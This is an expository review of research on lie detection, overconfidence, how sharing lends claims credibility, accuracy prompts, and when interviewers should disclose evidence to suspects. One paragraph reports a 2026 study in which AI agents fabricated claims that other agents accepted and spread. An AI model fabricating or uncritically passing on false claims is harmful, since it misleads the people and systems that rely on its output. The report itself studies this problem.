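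By this standard, the 1.6% figure proves little about the judges of the news videos. They earned their dollar by naming the quarter they thought most likely, which doesn't reveal how likely they thought it was. Suppose a third of the judges favoured each of the three upper quarters, and each judge gave a 35% chance to their favoured quarter, 20% to each of the other two upper quarters and 25% to the bottom quarter. Nobody would place themselves in the bottom quarter, yet the probabilities for each quarter would average 25% across the group, as they should.

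Their overestimation is much harder to explain this way. Rational people who know roughly how hard a task is may misjudge their own scores, but their errors should cancel out across a large group. Instead, the judges overestimated their scores by more than ten percentage points on average in both experiments. They could still be defended on the grounds that they had never done the task before and could reasonably have expected it to be easier. Their error would then be a mistaken belief about lie detection in general rather than about themselves, but it would still mislead anyone relying on their verdicts.

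The judges' rankings of themselves are a further sign that people underestimate how hard it is to detect lies. Benoît and Dubra note that most people usually rank themselves above average on simple tasks and below average on difficult ones. Detecting lies is very difficult, yet hardly any of the judges put themselves at the bottom. People may underestimate the difficulty because they so rarely find out when they have misjudged a stranger's honesty.

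### Whether surer verdicts are better verdicts

Older evidence suggests that judges' confidence doesn't rise and fall with their accuracy. If it did, even an overconfident judge could be useful. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 independent samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. Judges did feel surer when they took a statement to be true, whether or not it was.

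But a correlation of this kind compares judges with one another. It can show that confident people are no better at spotting lies than hesitant people, but not that a given person's confident verdicts are no better than their hesitant ones. Two judges might both be right 54% of the time, with one rating every verdict between 50% and 70% certain and the other between 70% and 90%. Both might also be right more often when they feel surer. Confidence would then be unrelated to accuracy across the two judges, even though each judge's confidence would help predict which of their own verdicts were right.

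*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* makes this objection to the earlier research and reports that high-confidence decisions about lying were more accurate than low-confidence ones. Signal detection theory predicts this result. If a judge can tell truths from lies at all, they are more likely to be right about a statement when their impression of it is far from the threshold for calling it a lie than when it is close.

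How much more likely a judge is to be right when an impression is strong depends on discrimination. An impression two standard deviations from the threshold is about as strong as impressions normally get. If truths and lies are equally common, an unbiased judge with the d′ of 0.24 that is typical of lie detection has a 62% chance of being right about a statement that gives such an impression. That is better than the usual 54% or so, but too low to justify feeling certain. With a d′ of 0.02, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's first group, the chance is 51%, so it is no surprise that those judges could not pick out their better verdicts, since hardly any were better than the rest.

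Confidence should therefore be more informative in tasks that people can do. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested this with the kinds of photographs people submit as evidence in consumer and insurance disputes, such as those of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each of the 136 participants, none of whom had forensic training, saw ten real images and ten AI-generated ones. They called each image real or synthetic, or said they were unsure, and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain).

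Participants were right 64.8% of the time, a d′ of about 0.76. Accuracy clearly tended to rise with confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7, although the 30% is odd because pure guesses should be right half the time. The trend fits the theory, in which a judge with this d′ has an 82% chance of being right about an impression two standard deviations from the threshold. The mixture of images probably helped, because it included some easy cases that participants could feel sure about. They caught 93% of the fakes from one generator but only 48.5% of those from another.

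Tan and colleagues describe the participants' confidence as well calibrated, but the participants were overconfident. They did have good resolution, meaning they tended to be more confident when they were right. The researchers converted each rating into a probability, with level 1 as 50%, level 7 as 100% and equal steps in between. On this scale, the average rating of 5.18 is about 85% certainty, 20 percentage points above actual accuracy. The exact gap depends on the conversion, because nobody told the participants that level 4 meant 75%. But complete certainty is hard to read as anything other than 100%, and participants who said they were completely certain were wrong almost one time in five.

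Slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth, with a median time of 12 seconds, were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth, with a median of about two minutes, were right 61% of the time. People probably took longer on harder images. Someone reviewing other people's verdicts has reason to look again at those given slowly or with low confidence, at least in a task with this much evidence.

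A fake photograph may contain visible errors that a practised lie does not. The study is good evidence that people's confidence can track their accuracy when there are visible clues, but it does little to show that a juror who feels certain about a witness is more likely to be right.

### What overconfidence changes

Overconfidence could do harm by making people worse at telling truths from lies, for instance because they pay less attention. It could also do harm without changing that ability, by affecting what people do after they judge a claim, such as whether they check their judgement, take advice or repeat the claim to others.

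Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,285 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections for *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, the largest study of overconfidence about false news. Respondents rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, eight from mainstream outlets and four false, and then estimated what percentage of Americans they were better than at recognising made-up news. About 90% considered themselves above average. Three in four rated themselves too highly, and the average overrating was 22 percentiles. The lowest-scoring quarter placed themselves around the 63rd percentile, not far below the 74th percentile that the highest-scoring quarter claimed.

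Poor self-knowledge explains only some of this pattern. The test had only twelve headlines, so some people in the bottom quarter were just unlucky. Nobody paid respondents to answer accurately, and a person who claims the 70th percentile may mean several things. If respondents meant the rank they expected on average, rational answers would have averaged 50, but the actual average was 69.

Overconfident respondents were more likely to visit websites known for false news, and more willing to like or share false headlines. They were also worse at distinguishing true from false claims about a recent political controversy.

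But this measure of overconfidence is a person's self-rating minus their actual rank. People with low ranks tend to score high on it, so it would correlate with poor judgement even if self-belief had no effect. Lyons and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the self-rating that actual ability did not predict. People with inflated self-ratings were still more willing to like or share false stories, especially ones that suited their politics. However, they were no longer significantly worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the gap between their willingness to share mainstream and false stories was no smaller than other people's. They seem to have been more willing to share news in general, including false news.

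The studies of lies also suggest that overconfidence doesn't damage discrimination, because more confident judges did neither better nor worse in DePaulo and colleagues' samples or in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's. In a third experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, judges who overestimated their accuracy were more likely to pass on a false video, but the measure of overconfidence depended partly on their actual accuracy.

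None of this evidence is causal. Habitual readers of false news might become overconfident because they believe what they read, or a third factor might cause both the reading and the overconfidence. Lyons and colleagues suggest a more conclusive experiment, in which researchers tell some people how they rank and see whether their behaviour changes. Overconfidence might also harm discrimination slowly, by making people resist training and correction, and a study that measures both in one sitting would miss this.

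For now, the evidence better supports the view that overconfidence mostly affects what people do after they reach a verdict. This can still lead to large losses. Suppose a wrong verdict costs £10, and a check that always reveals the truth costs £4. A judge who thinks they are right 66% of the time expects to lose £3.40 by trusting their verdict, so they skip the check. If they are actually right half the time, they lose £5 on average, which is £1 more than the check would have cost. A judge who feels sure also has less reason to heed a machine's warning or a colleague's doubts. Where no check or advice is available, overconfidence doesn't change how often the judge is wrong, but it can still mislead others who take that confidence as a sign of accuracy.

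## When a claim is passed on

People often forward a story to a friend without saying whether they have checked it. The friend may still assume that somebody has looked at the story and found it believable, so passing a claim on can act as an endorsement even when the sharer adds no comment.

The value of this endorsement depends on how well the sharer can tell true stories from false ones, and on whether they pick stories because they are true. Someone who shares whatever seems believable and entertaining reveals something about their beliefs and tastes, but not much about the facts. Overconfidence could mislead both the sharer and the recipient. The sharer may feel sure enough to forward a claim they have misjudged, and the recipient, who also thinks lies are easier to spot than they are, may assume that the sharer would have noticed if the claim were false.

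### Two judges in a row

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this in their third experiment, using 16 of the 20 videos from their first. They divided the videos into two sets of eight. Both sets showed the same eight senders, with a different video of each sender in each set, and four senders were lying in each set. A sender with an honest face therefore couldn't make lies or truths look more believable across the experiment.

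A first judge watched all eight videos in one set and decided whether each sender was lying, earning $1 if a randomly drawn verdict was correct. The first judge then picked one video to share. A second judge saw a still image and a short title for each of the eight videos, with the word "SHARED" above the one the first judge had picked. The second judge chose four videos to watch and judged those, again for a possible $1.

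In the truth treatment, 384 first judges had to pick a video that was interesting and true. They earned 50 cents if the second judge watched it and its sender was telling the truth. In the belief treatment, 371 first judges earned 50 cents if the second judge watched the video and believed it, whether or not it was true. The second judges knew which rule applied. In one control group, 198 second judges saw a recommended video, but their choices didn't affect what the first judge earned. In the other, 185 saw no recommendation.

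### Why first judges shared lies

Half of the videos were lies, but lies made up 62.0% of those that first judges shared in the truth treatment and 58.2% in the belief treatment. Few of these judges knowingly shared a lie, since they had believed about nine in ten of the videos they shared. Paying them to share the truth helped little because they didn't know which videos were true.

Mistaken belief explains how a lie gets passed on, but not why more lies than truths were passed on, because first judges believed both about equally often. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to the invented stories being more interesting. Senders who saw a blank screen could make up anything, while those who saw a headline had to describe it. The results for individual videos fit this explanation. In the truth treatment, 73% of first judges believed the true account of a museum mixing old and new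 art, and 66% believed the invented one about middle-aged men playing tag. Yet 20% shared the story about tag and only 9% shared the one about the museum.

First judges also tended to share the videos that more of them believed, with a correlation of about 0.7 across all 16 videos. The most shared video was the invented city fire, which 85% believed and 31% shared. Only 2% shared the truthful description of four plates of shells, which 90% had rejected.

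Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report in their appendix that lies made up 82% of shares in the first set of videos and 44% in the second. In the first set, judges believed 62% of the lies and 36% of the truths. In the second, they believed 40% of the lies and 62% of the truths. If credibility alone had decided what people shared, truths should have led in the second set by roughly as much as lies led in the first. They were only slightly ahead, which suggests that the invented stories had some extra appeal.

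Eight invented stories are too few to show that lies in general are more interesting than the truth. The first two experiments provide some further evidence. In both, judges earned money for picking the video that other participants most often chose to share. Lies made up between 57% and 60% of their choices in the first experiment, and 56.6% in the second, which used 84 new videos. This makes it less likely that the result was a fluke caused by a few stories. The lies may still have done well because the alternatives came from a front page of the *New York Times*, where many of the stories were rather dry.

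First judges who overestimated their own accuracy were more likely to share a lie. In an exploratory analysis, overestimating by an extra ten percentage points went with about a four-point higher chance of sharing a lie. The relationship held for judges who got fewer than half of their verdicts right and for those who did better. But some of it comes from how overestimation is measured, because wrongly believing a lie both lowers a judge's accuracy score and gives them another lie they might share. Dividing the judges into these two groups reduces the problem but does not remove it.

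### How the second judges reacted

Second judges were more likely to watch a video if the first judge had shared it. They had to watch half of the videos, so without a recommendation they would watch a given video about 50% of the time. In the truth treatment, 76% of them watched the shared video, compared with 70% in the belief treatment and 64% when the first judge had no money at stake.

Sharing also made people more inclined to believe what they watched. The table compares judges who saw no recommendation with judges in the truth treatment. For the truth treatment, it includes only verdicts on shared videos.

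| | No recommendation | Shared video, truth treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verdicts | 740 | 290 |
| Verdicts that concerned a lie | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Lies that judges believed | 51.5% | 66.8% |
| Truths that judges believed | 49.4% | 67.0% |
| Believed lies, as a share of all verdicts | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Correct verdicts | 48.9% | 45.2% |

Second judges believed about two thirds of shared videos, whether or not the sender was lying. Sharing therefore gave them a truth bias, while their ability to tell lies from truths stayed at about zero.

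Believed lies rose from 27.3% to 43.1% of verdicts, an increase of 15.8 percentage points. Part of the increase arose because a shared video was more likely to be a lie. If judges had gone on believing 51.5% of lies, this change alone would have brought the figure to 33.2%:

0.645 × 0.515 = 0.332

That is about 6 of the 15.8 points. The other 10 come from greater belief in the lies that judges watched.

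The "SHARED" label explains only part of those 10 points, because first judges tended to pick lies that most people find convincing. The results for individual videos suggest that judges who saw no label would have believed about 57% of the lies that first judges shared. The choice of convincing lies therefore accounts for about 4 points and the label for about 6. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also compared verdicts on the same video with and without the label, and estimated that in the truth treatment the label raised belief by 8.5 percentage points, for truths and lies together. Second judges chose what to watch, so those who picked a shared video may already have been more inclined to believe it. A statistical model that allowed for this choice gave a very similar result.

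The fall in accuracy on shared videos, from 48.9% to 45.2%, was not statistically significant. It is also a poor measure of the judges' skill, because trusting judges score lower whenever more of the videos are lies. Over all four videos they watched, second judges in the truth treatment were right about 49% of the time, the same as judges who saw no recommendation. The evidence that sharing leads people to believe more lies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes them less accurate.

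In the belief treatment, the label raised belief in a given video by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people discount a recommendation from someone who gains by being believed. That is plausible, especially as the label raised belief by 13 points when the first judge had nothing to gain. But the difference between the truth and belief treatments was not significant, so the experiment can't establish that the sharer's incentive mattered.

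First judges in the belief treatment shared slightly fewer lies, even though they earned money for being believed. By contrast, Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, found that paying social media users to be perceived as truthful made their messages less truthful. His study concerns subjects such as politics, where recipients want certain things to be true and a sender may gain credibility by telling them what they want to hear. Descriptions of museums and city fires offer less scope for that, and the first judges could hardly tell which descriptions were lies.

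Sharing rates influenced judges less than a recommendation from one person did. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 371 further judges what percentage of earlier participants had shared each of the 20 original videos. The percentages came from two groups of earlier participants, so some judges learned that 46% had shared the city fire video and others that 12% had. When the rate shown for the same video was one standard deviation higher, belief in it rose by only about one percentage point. Judges who saw the rates were right 48.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who didn't, a small but statistically significant drop, yet they were just as confident. They knew that the sharers had earned money for picking popular videos, so they had little reason to treat a high rate as a sign of truth.

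### What to infer from a share

A share is evidence that a claim is true only if people are more likely to share it when it is true. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship, with odds meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a share = odds before × (chance of sharing a truth ÷ chance of sharing a lie)

In the truth treatment, half of the videos were true, but truths made up 38% of shares and lies 62%. The odds that a video was true were therefore 1 overall and 0.61 if it had been shared. A second judge who knew these figures should have trusted shared videos less than the others, and could have been right about 62% of them by calling every one a lie.

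The second judges could not have known this. They could reasonably suppose that someone who had watched all eight videos, and who earned money for sharing a true one, would pick a true one more often than not. But they wrongly assumed that the first judge could tell which videos were true, and people make the same mistake about their own ability.

Even a sharer with ordinary skill at detecting lies provides very weak evidence. On the standard averages for lie detection, people believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If they shared only what they believed, and had no preference between believed truths and believed lies, a share would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 61/53, or 1.15. That raises a 50% chance to just under 54%. This gain would disappear if people were just 15% more likely to share a lie they believed than a truth they believed.

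News is different because readers can often tell true from false. Tang and Millet (2026), in *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, tested 271 people on real and fake posts. The participants recognised 77% of the real posts and 57% of the fake ones, so they took 43% of the fakes to be real. If people like these shared only the posts they thought were real, and had no other preference, a share would multiply the odds that a post is real by 77/43, or 1.79, and raise an even chance to 64%. How much a recipient should infer from a share therefore depends on whether the sharer could tell if the claim was true. A friend who shares a video of a stranger's story has probably learned nothing about its truth from the stranger's manner, but a friend who knows the subject may be worth listening to.

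### How thinking about sharing affects judgement

The 64% figure rests on the assumption that people judge news as well when deciding what to share as they do in a test of accuracy. *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, 2023) found that they judge it worse. In the study, 3,157 American Facebook or Twitter users saw true and false headlines about politics and Covid-19. Some rated only accuracy, and others also said whether they would share each headline. Compared with people who rated only accuracy, those asked about sharing first were 35% worse at telling true from false, and those asked about it just after rating accuracy were 18% worse, according to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*.

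Epstein and colleagues considered two explanations. People might want to be consistent, so that someone who has just said they would share a headline feels obliged to call it accurate. Alternatively, thinking about sharing might distract them and make their judgements noisier. In *Social media*, her commentary on the study, Reyna (2023) says that the results support distraction. She also points out that people don't lose the ability to judge accuracy, because they do better with the same headlines when they have only accuracy to think about.

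This may be why the damage doesn't seem to build up over time. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* found no direct relationship between the time Americans spent on popular platforms and their ability to tell true claims from false ones, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news.

Distraction can't explain the lies that people shared in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's experiment. The first judges gave all their verdicts before they picked a video to share, and they were already so bad at telling lies from truth that distraction could hardly have made them worse.

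Other research compares what people share with what they believe. Earlier studies of this kind worded the two questions differently, asking whether a claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge" but whether people "would consider" sharing it. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports experiments that tried each wording with each question. The wording affected how well people's answers about sharing separated accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but not how well their answers about accuracy did. Some of the apparent gap between belief and sharing may therefore come from the difference in wording. Epstein and colleagues' main result doesn't have this problem, because they compared judgements of accuracy with other judgements of accuracy.

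### Reminding people about accuracy

If people share false news because they are not thinking about accuracy, then reminding them about accuracy should reduce how much of it they share. Researchers call this reminder an accuracy prompt. They typically ask people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before deciding which other headlines they would share.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 experiments that their own group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy prompts reduced the average willingness to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309, about a tenth. Willingness to share true headlines hardly changed, from 0.396 to 0.404. The gap between true and false headlines grew by 72%, but that percentage is large mainly because the initial gap was so small.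 After a prompt, people were still about three quarters as willing to share false headlines as true ones.

Pennycook and Rand included every relevant experiment regardless of its result, which rules out selective publication within their group. Results from smaller studies elsewhere differ on the effect of prompts. In *Good news or bad news?*, a prompt made 40 high-school students less willing to share both false headlines (3.85 to 3.29 on the rating scale) and true ones (3.80 to 3.44). The prompt changed their response bias but not their d′, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* found that a nudge widened the gap between true and false headlines. It tested sets in which 12.5%, 20% or 50% of the headlines were false, and found no significant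 evidence that the benefit depended on the proportion.

Tests on real platforms have had mixed results. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports randomised trials with 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. Advertisements reminding people to think about accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation by about as much as digital advertising usually changes behaviour. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) reported null results from advertising campaigns aimed at 967,640 Twitter users. The campaigns used a video about emotional manipulation that had worked in earlier tests.

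A reminder to think about accuracy can only help people use knowledge they already have. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's first judges had, in effect, a very strong reminder. They had just judged every video for money, and in the truth treatment they earned more for sharing a true one, but they still shared mostly lies.

It is unclear how much false news spreads on social media because people are inattentive and how much because they believe it. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, supports a large role for belief. Participants were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged that particular claim. But they rated each claim for truth before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

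Why people share a claim affects which remedies are likely to work. *Self-certification* requires people to say that a post is true before they can share it. This should stop careless sharing, but in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's experiment it would have blocked only about one share in ten, because the first judges believed the rest.

Rewards for accuracy have a similar limit. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* reports six experiments with 951 participants, in which tying social rewards and punishments to the truth of a post considerably increased the proportion of true information people shared. *Truth warrants* proposes letting users financially guarantee the truth of what they share. In three large studies, this improved the quality of the news people shared and made news seem more accurate. The extra trust is justified if people mainly guarantee claims they have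 good reason to believe. If they are as poorly informed as the judges of the lie videos, their guarantees could make their mistakes more persuasive.

### Sharing outside the laboratory

The "SHARED" label came from someone the second judges didn't know. A friend's recommendation might count for more. *It's not social media* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People were more likely to believe the theories if they had heard them from people they knew than from social media or news outlets. This doesn't prove that the people they knew persuaded them, since those inclined to believe such theories may also have friends who repeat them.

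Social media may weaken the endorsement instead. Pfänder and Altay found that people were more sceptical of headlines formatted as social media posts than of similar headlines in plain text. Users also know that others share things for many reasons, whereas the second judges in the truth treatment knew that the first judge earned money for sharing a true video.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook during the 2020 American election. The researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of consenting users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news by the end. The experiment had no detectable effect on their political beliefs or opinions. This is evidence against sharing having large effects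 on people's general outlook. It is weaker evidence about whether people believe a particular false story because someone shared it, since the researchers removed the posts themselves and not just the sign that someone had shared them.

AI systems that read one another's output can also pass on false claims. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents could talk to one another and search a shared web, where one agent's fabrication could become another's evidence. Agents accepted up to 96% of the false claims, and some of the false beliefs persisted after the fabricator withdrew. Refuting specific claims worked better than general warnings but did not eliminate the false beliefs.

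## Disclosing evidence to a suspected liar

Someone who receives a shared claim often has nothing to check it against, but an investigator with independent evidence can compare it with what a suspect says. This comparison reveals much less if the suspect already knows what the evidence is, so the investigator has to decide when to disclose it.

Police often have to decide whether to disclose evidence to a suspect. *Strategic disclosure of evidence* (Sukumar, Wade and Hodgson, 2016) cites an analysis of 161 recorded interviews in London, in which presenting evidence was the officers' most common way of getting information from suspects.

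### How timing changes a suspect's answers

Suppose the police find a man's fingerprint on the steering wheel of a stolen car. He may be the thief, or he may be a passer-by who found the car unlocked and reached in to switch off its lights.

With early disclosure, the officer first tells the suspect about the fingerprint. A thief can then invent the same story about the lights that an honest passer-by would give, so the answer doesn't help the officer tell them apart.

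With late disclosure, the officer first asks the man to describe his day, then asks whether he saw the car, touched it or has ever been inside it. A thief who doesn't know about the fingerprint will probably deny all three. The passer-by has little reason to hide what he did and will probably mention the lights. When the officer reveals the fingerprint, the thief has to explain why he denied touching the car.

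With gradual disclosure, the officer also starts with questions but then reveals the evidence in steps. The officer might first mention information placing the suspect in the street, then say that he touched the car, and finally that his fingerprint was on the wheel. A thief may deny being there, then admit walking past, then mention the lights. Each new answer fits what he has just heard but contradicts what he said before.

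Researchers use "statement-evidence inconsistency" for a conflict between a suspect's account and the evidence, and "within-statement inconsistency" for a change in the suspect's story during the interview. Liars who keep adapting their story produce more within-statement inconsistencies than those who stick to a denial, but fewer statement-evidence inconsistencies.

Both methods rely on guilty and innocent people behaving differently when they don't know what evidence the questioner has. According to Sukumar and colleagues, liars tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts to look innocent, while people telling the truth generally don't.

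### The Strategic Use of Evidence technique

The psychologist Maria Hartwig and her colleagues turned this idea into an interviewing method called the Strategic Use of Evidence. Before the interview, the questioner assesses what the evidence establishes and what innocent explanations the suspect could give for it. The questioner then asks for a free account, using open questions that don't hint at the evidence, followed by specific questions that test each innocent explanation. The questioner discloses the evidence only after these questions, and asks the suspect to explain any conflict with their account.

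The specific questions close off explanations that a liar could otherwise invent later. A thief who has said he never touched the car can't easily claim afterwards that he switched off its lights. The questions also give an innocent man several chances to mention the lights before anyone confronts him.

A later addition, the Evidence Framing Matrix, is a guide to revealing a single piece of evidence in steps. The questioner can vary the strength of the source they mention and how specific they are about what it shows. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects*, give the example of a man killed in his villa after his birthday party, where the police have found a guest's fingerprints on a wine glass. An interviewer could start by saying they have information that the guest was in the city, without naming the source, and work up to the fingerprints on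 the glass.

Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, tested the timing of disclosure with 195 people who played guilty or innocent suspects in a mock theft. Interviewers disclosed the evidence early, late all at once, or late in steps. The difference in inconsistencies between guilty and innocent suspects was largest when interviewers disclosed the evidence in steps. It was smaller but significant when they disclosed it late all at once.

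Other comparisons of gradual and late disclosure conflict. Sukumar and colleagues describe experiments with a video game in which liars played terrorists and truth-tellers played builders, and the game generated suspicious evidence about both. In these experiments, gradual disclosure led to better lie detection than late disclosure. But when students in another study carried out mock terrorist tasks, such as moving bomb materials, late disclosure produced more signs of lying than gradual disclosure.

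### How much late disclosure helps

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005) introduced the technique in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, an experiment in which 116 observers judged 58 suspects. Observers were right 61.7% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late and 42.9% when it was disclosed early. After late disclosure, they identified 67.6% of the lies.

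These percentages are consistent with each observer giving one verdict, with 37 of 60 correct after late disclosure and 24 of 56 after early disclosure. If so, observers in the late condition correctly classified 23 of 34 lies and 14 of 26 truths, a d′ of about 0.55. That is more than twice the average of 0.24 in ordinary lie detection, but 60 verdicts are too few for a precise estimate.

The 19-point gap between the conditions probably overstates the benefit of late disclosure. Observers in the early condition did worse than guessing, which may have been bad luck in such a small group. Accuracy in the late condition was about eight points above the usual 54%.

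The technique can also help questioners detect lies. In a 2006 experiment that Sukumar and colleagues describe, police trainees questioned students about a stolen wallet. When the trainees disclosed their evidence late, lying students contradicted it more often, and the trainees were better at judging who was lying.

Hartwig, Granhag and Luke combined eight studies in a 2014 meta-analysis, which Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021) updated in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, list the effect as d = 1.06 in the original analysis, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.43. For the update they give g = 1.72, with an interval from 1.18 to 2.25. (The statistic g is a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.)

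These effects are much larger than the d of about 0.4 for people's ordinary ability to tell lies from truths, but they measure how much suspects contradict the evidence. A judge still has to notice the contradictions and interpret them correctly.

Oleszkiewicz and Watson also found signs of small-study effects, where smaller studies tend to report larger effects, possibly because of selective publication. The increase from 1.06 to 1.72 is therefore poor evidence that the technique works better than researchers first thought, and the true effect could be smaller than either figure. The direction of the effect is better supported. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often after late or gradual disclosure than after early disclosure.

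Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) found similar results in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, in which they interviewed 101 people who played guilty suspects in a theft. Disclosing evidence late produced more inconsistencies of both kinds. It did not affect rapport or lead suspects to reveal more new information about the crime.

Confronting suspects with their contradictions may be a better way to get new information. In a mock-crime experiment with 90 guilty participants, this produced more admissions than disclosing all the evidence at the start or disclosing none (Tekin et al., 2015, *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions from guilty suspects*). The tactic works by changing how much evidence suspects think the interviewer has. A suspect who has just been caught in one contradiction may assume that the interviewer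 can also disprove the next lie.

### Asking questions and checking facts

Withholding evidence is part of a broader approach that Levine calls active lie detection. Judges ask questions, learn the background and compare what the person says with what they can find out, rather than passively watching for signs of dishonesty. Most lies outside the laboratory are likewise discovered through evidence or confessions.

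Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports some of the results Levine cites. Judges reached up to 75% accuracy when they knew the context of an interview, such as the alleged crime and whether the person was a suspect, witness or victim. In a 2001 study, students scored 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. Expert questioning produced accuracy of up to 77%, and withholding evidence produced 85%. These successful results come from separate experiments, so they show what is possible, but not what a typical questioner would achieve or which method is best.

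Questioning can also make judgements worse. Levine warns that poor questions can make honest people nervous and uncertain. Observers may then take their difficulty with the questions as a sign of dishonesty.

Checking for consistency helps mainly when the judge can compare a statement with outside facts. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars contradicted the evidence much more than truth-tellers did (g = 1.38), but they were about as consistent as truth-tellers across separate accounts by the same person (g = 0.05). Contradictions within a single account were slightly more common among liars (g = 0.22), though this result was fragile. The evidence on whether members of a lying group contradict one another was inconclusive.

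If inconsistency scores followed a bell curve with the same spread for liars and truth-tellers, the best cut-off would classify about 75% of people correctly at a g of 1.38 and 51% at a g of 0.05.

A common explanation for the tiny difference between separate accounts is that liars memorise a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct events from memory and make small mistakes. A questioner might therefore expose more liars by making their stories harder to repeat.

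In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) tested judges on interviews from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 24 innocent people carried out four tasks, while 24 guilty people committed a mock crime and then claimed to have done the tasks. An interviewer asked each of them 16 short questions, some about minor details such as the number of chairs in the office, and pressed them to answer quickly. A week later, each suspect unexpectedly had to answer the same questions again.

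Masip and colleagues then gave 475 students and 142 police officers written transcripts showing each suspect's two sets of answers side by side. One group in each experiment judged the suspects however they liked. Other groups had to either count particular features and apply a cut-off or check the answers against a list of correct ones.

| Basis for the verdict | Students correct | Officers correct |
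|---|---|---|
| Matching answers to all questions | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Matching answers to central questions | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Own judgement, no instructions | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Evasive answers | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Matching and evasive answers combined | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| List of correct answers | 98.8% | 98.9% |

Uninstructed judges were right about 75% of the time because they could see the two interviews together. About 90% of the students in this group said they compared the answers, and many also noticed when suspects didn't know something. The original interviewers, who each questioned a given suspect only once, were right 54% of the time, even though they could watch the suspects' faces.

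The judges never saw the suspects, so they had gained better information rather than more skill at reading behaviour. Judges who had the correct answers were almost always right, and police officers did no better than students who judged the same transcripts.

The high scores for evasive answers are harder to apply elsewhere. Masip and colleagues took the cut-offs from a statistical analysis of the same 48 suspects, and nobody would know the right cut-off for a new case in advance. An answer such as "I don't remember" is also a poor sign of lying if an honest person would have forgotten too. The 75% figure doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it comes from interviews designed to make repeating a lie difficult. Real suspects may expect a second interview and rehearse for it.

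### Practising on simulated suspects

An interviewer can know how the Strategic Use of Evidence technique works and still be unable to use it in conversation. Role-play with actors is expensive, so Li and colleagues built two simulated suspects with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Both were guilty, and the researchers instructed the model to omit or deny incriminating facts until the interviewer presented strong evidence.

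Li and colleagues then had 78 people each interview one human volunteer about explosives in a backpack at a train station. Half the volunteers played the bomber and lied, while the others told the truth about having left a backpack there by accident. A third of the interviewers had no training, a third received written and video instruction, and a third received the same instruction and then practised on the simulated suspects, with feedback.

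| | No training | Instruction | Instruction and AI practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46.2% | 61.5% | 88.5% |
| Liars identified | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Honest suspects identified | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Conflicts with the evidence per liar | 1.46 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Conflicts with the evidence per honest suspect | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

Both kinds of training tripled the number of times liars contradicted the evidence, but trained interviewers caught only one more liar than untrained ones. The gain in accuracy came from no longer accusing honest suspects. Interviewers who had only received instruction drew as many contradictions from liars as those who had also practised, but they still disbelieved seven of the 13 honest suspects.

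Practice may have taught interviewers what a liar's contradictions look like, so that they noticed when honest suspects didn't contradict themselves. But the honest suspects interviewed by the group that practised were also unusually open, which would have made them easier to believe. The difference in accuracy between the two trained groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the group that practised had about half an hour more training. Li and colleagues also did not allow suspects to stay silent, and gave interviewers evidence that was certain to be correct.

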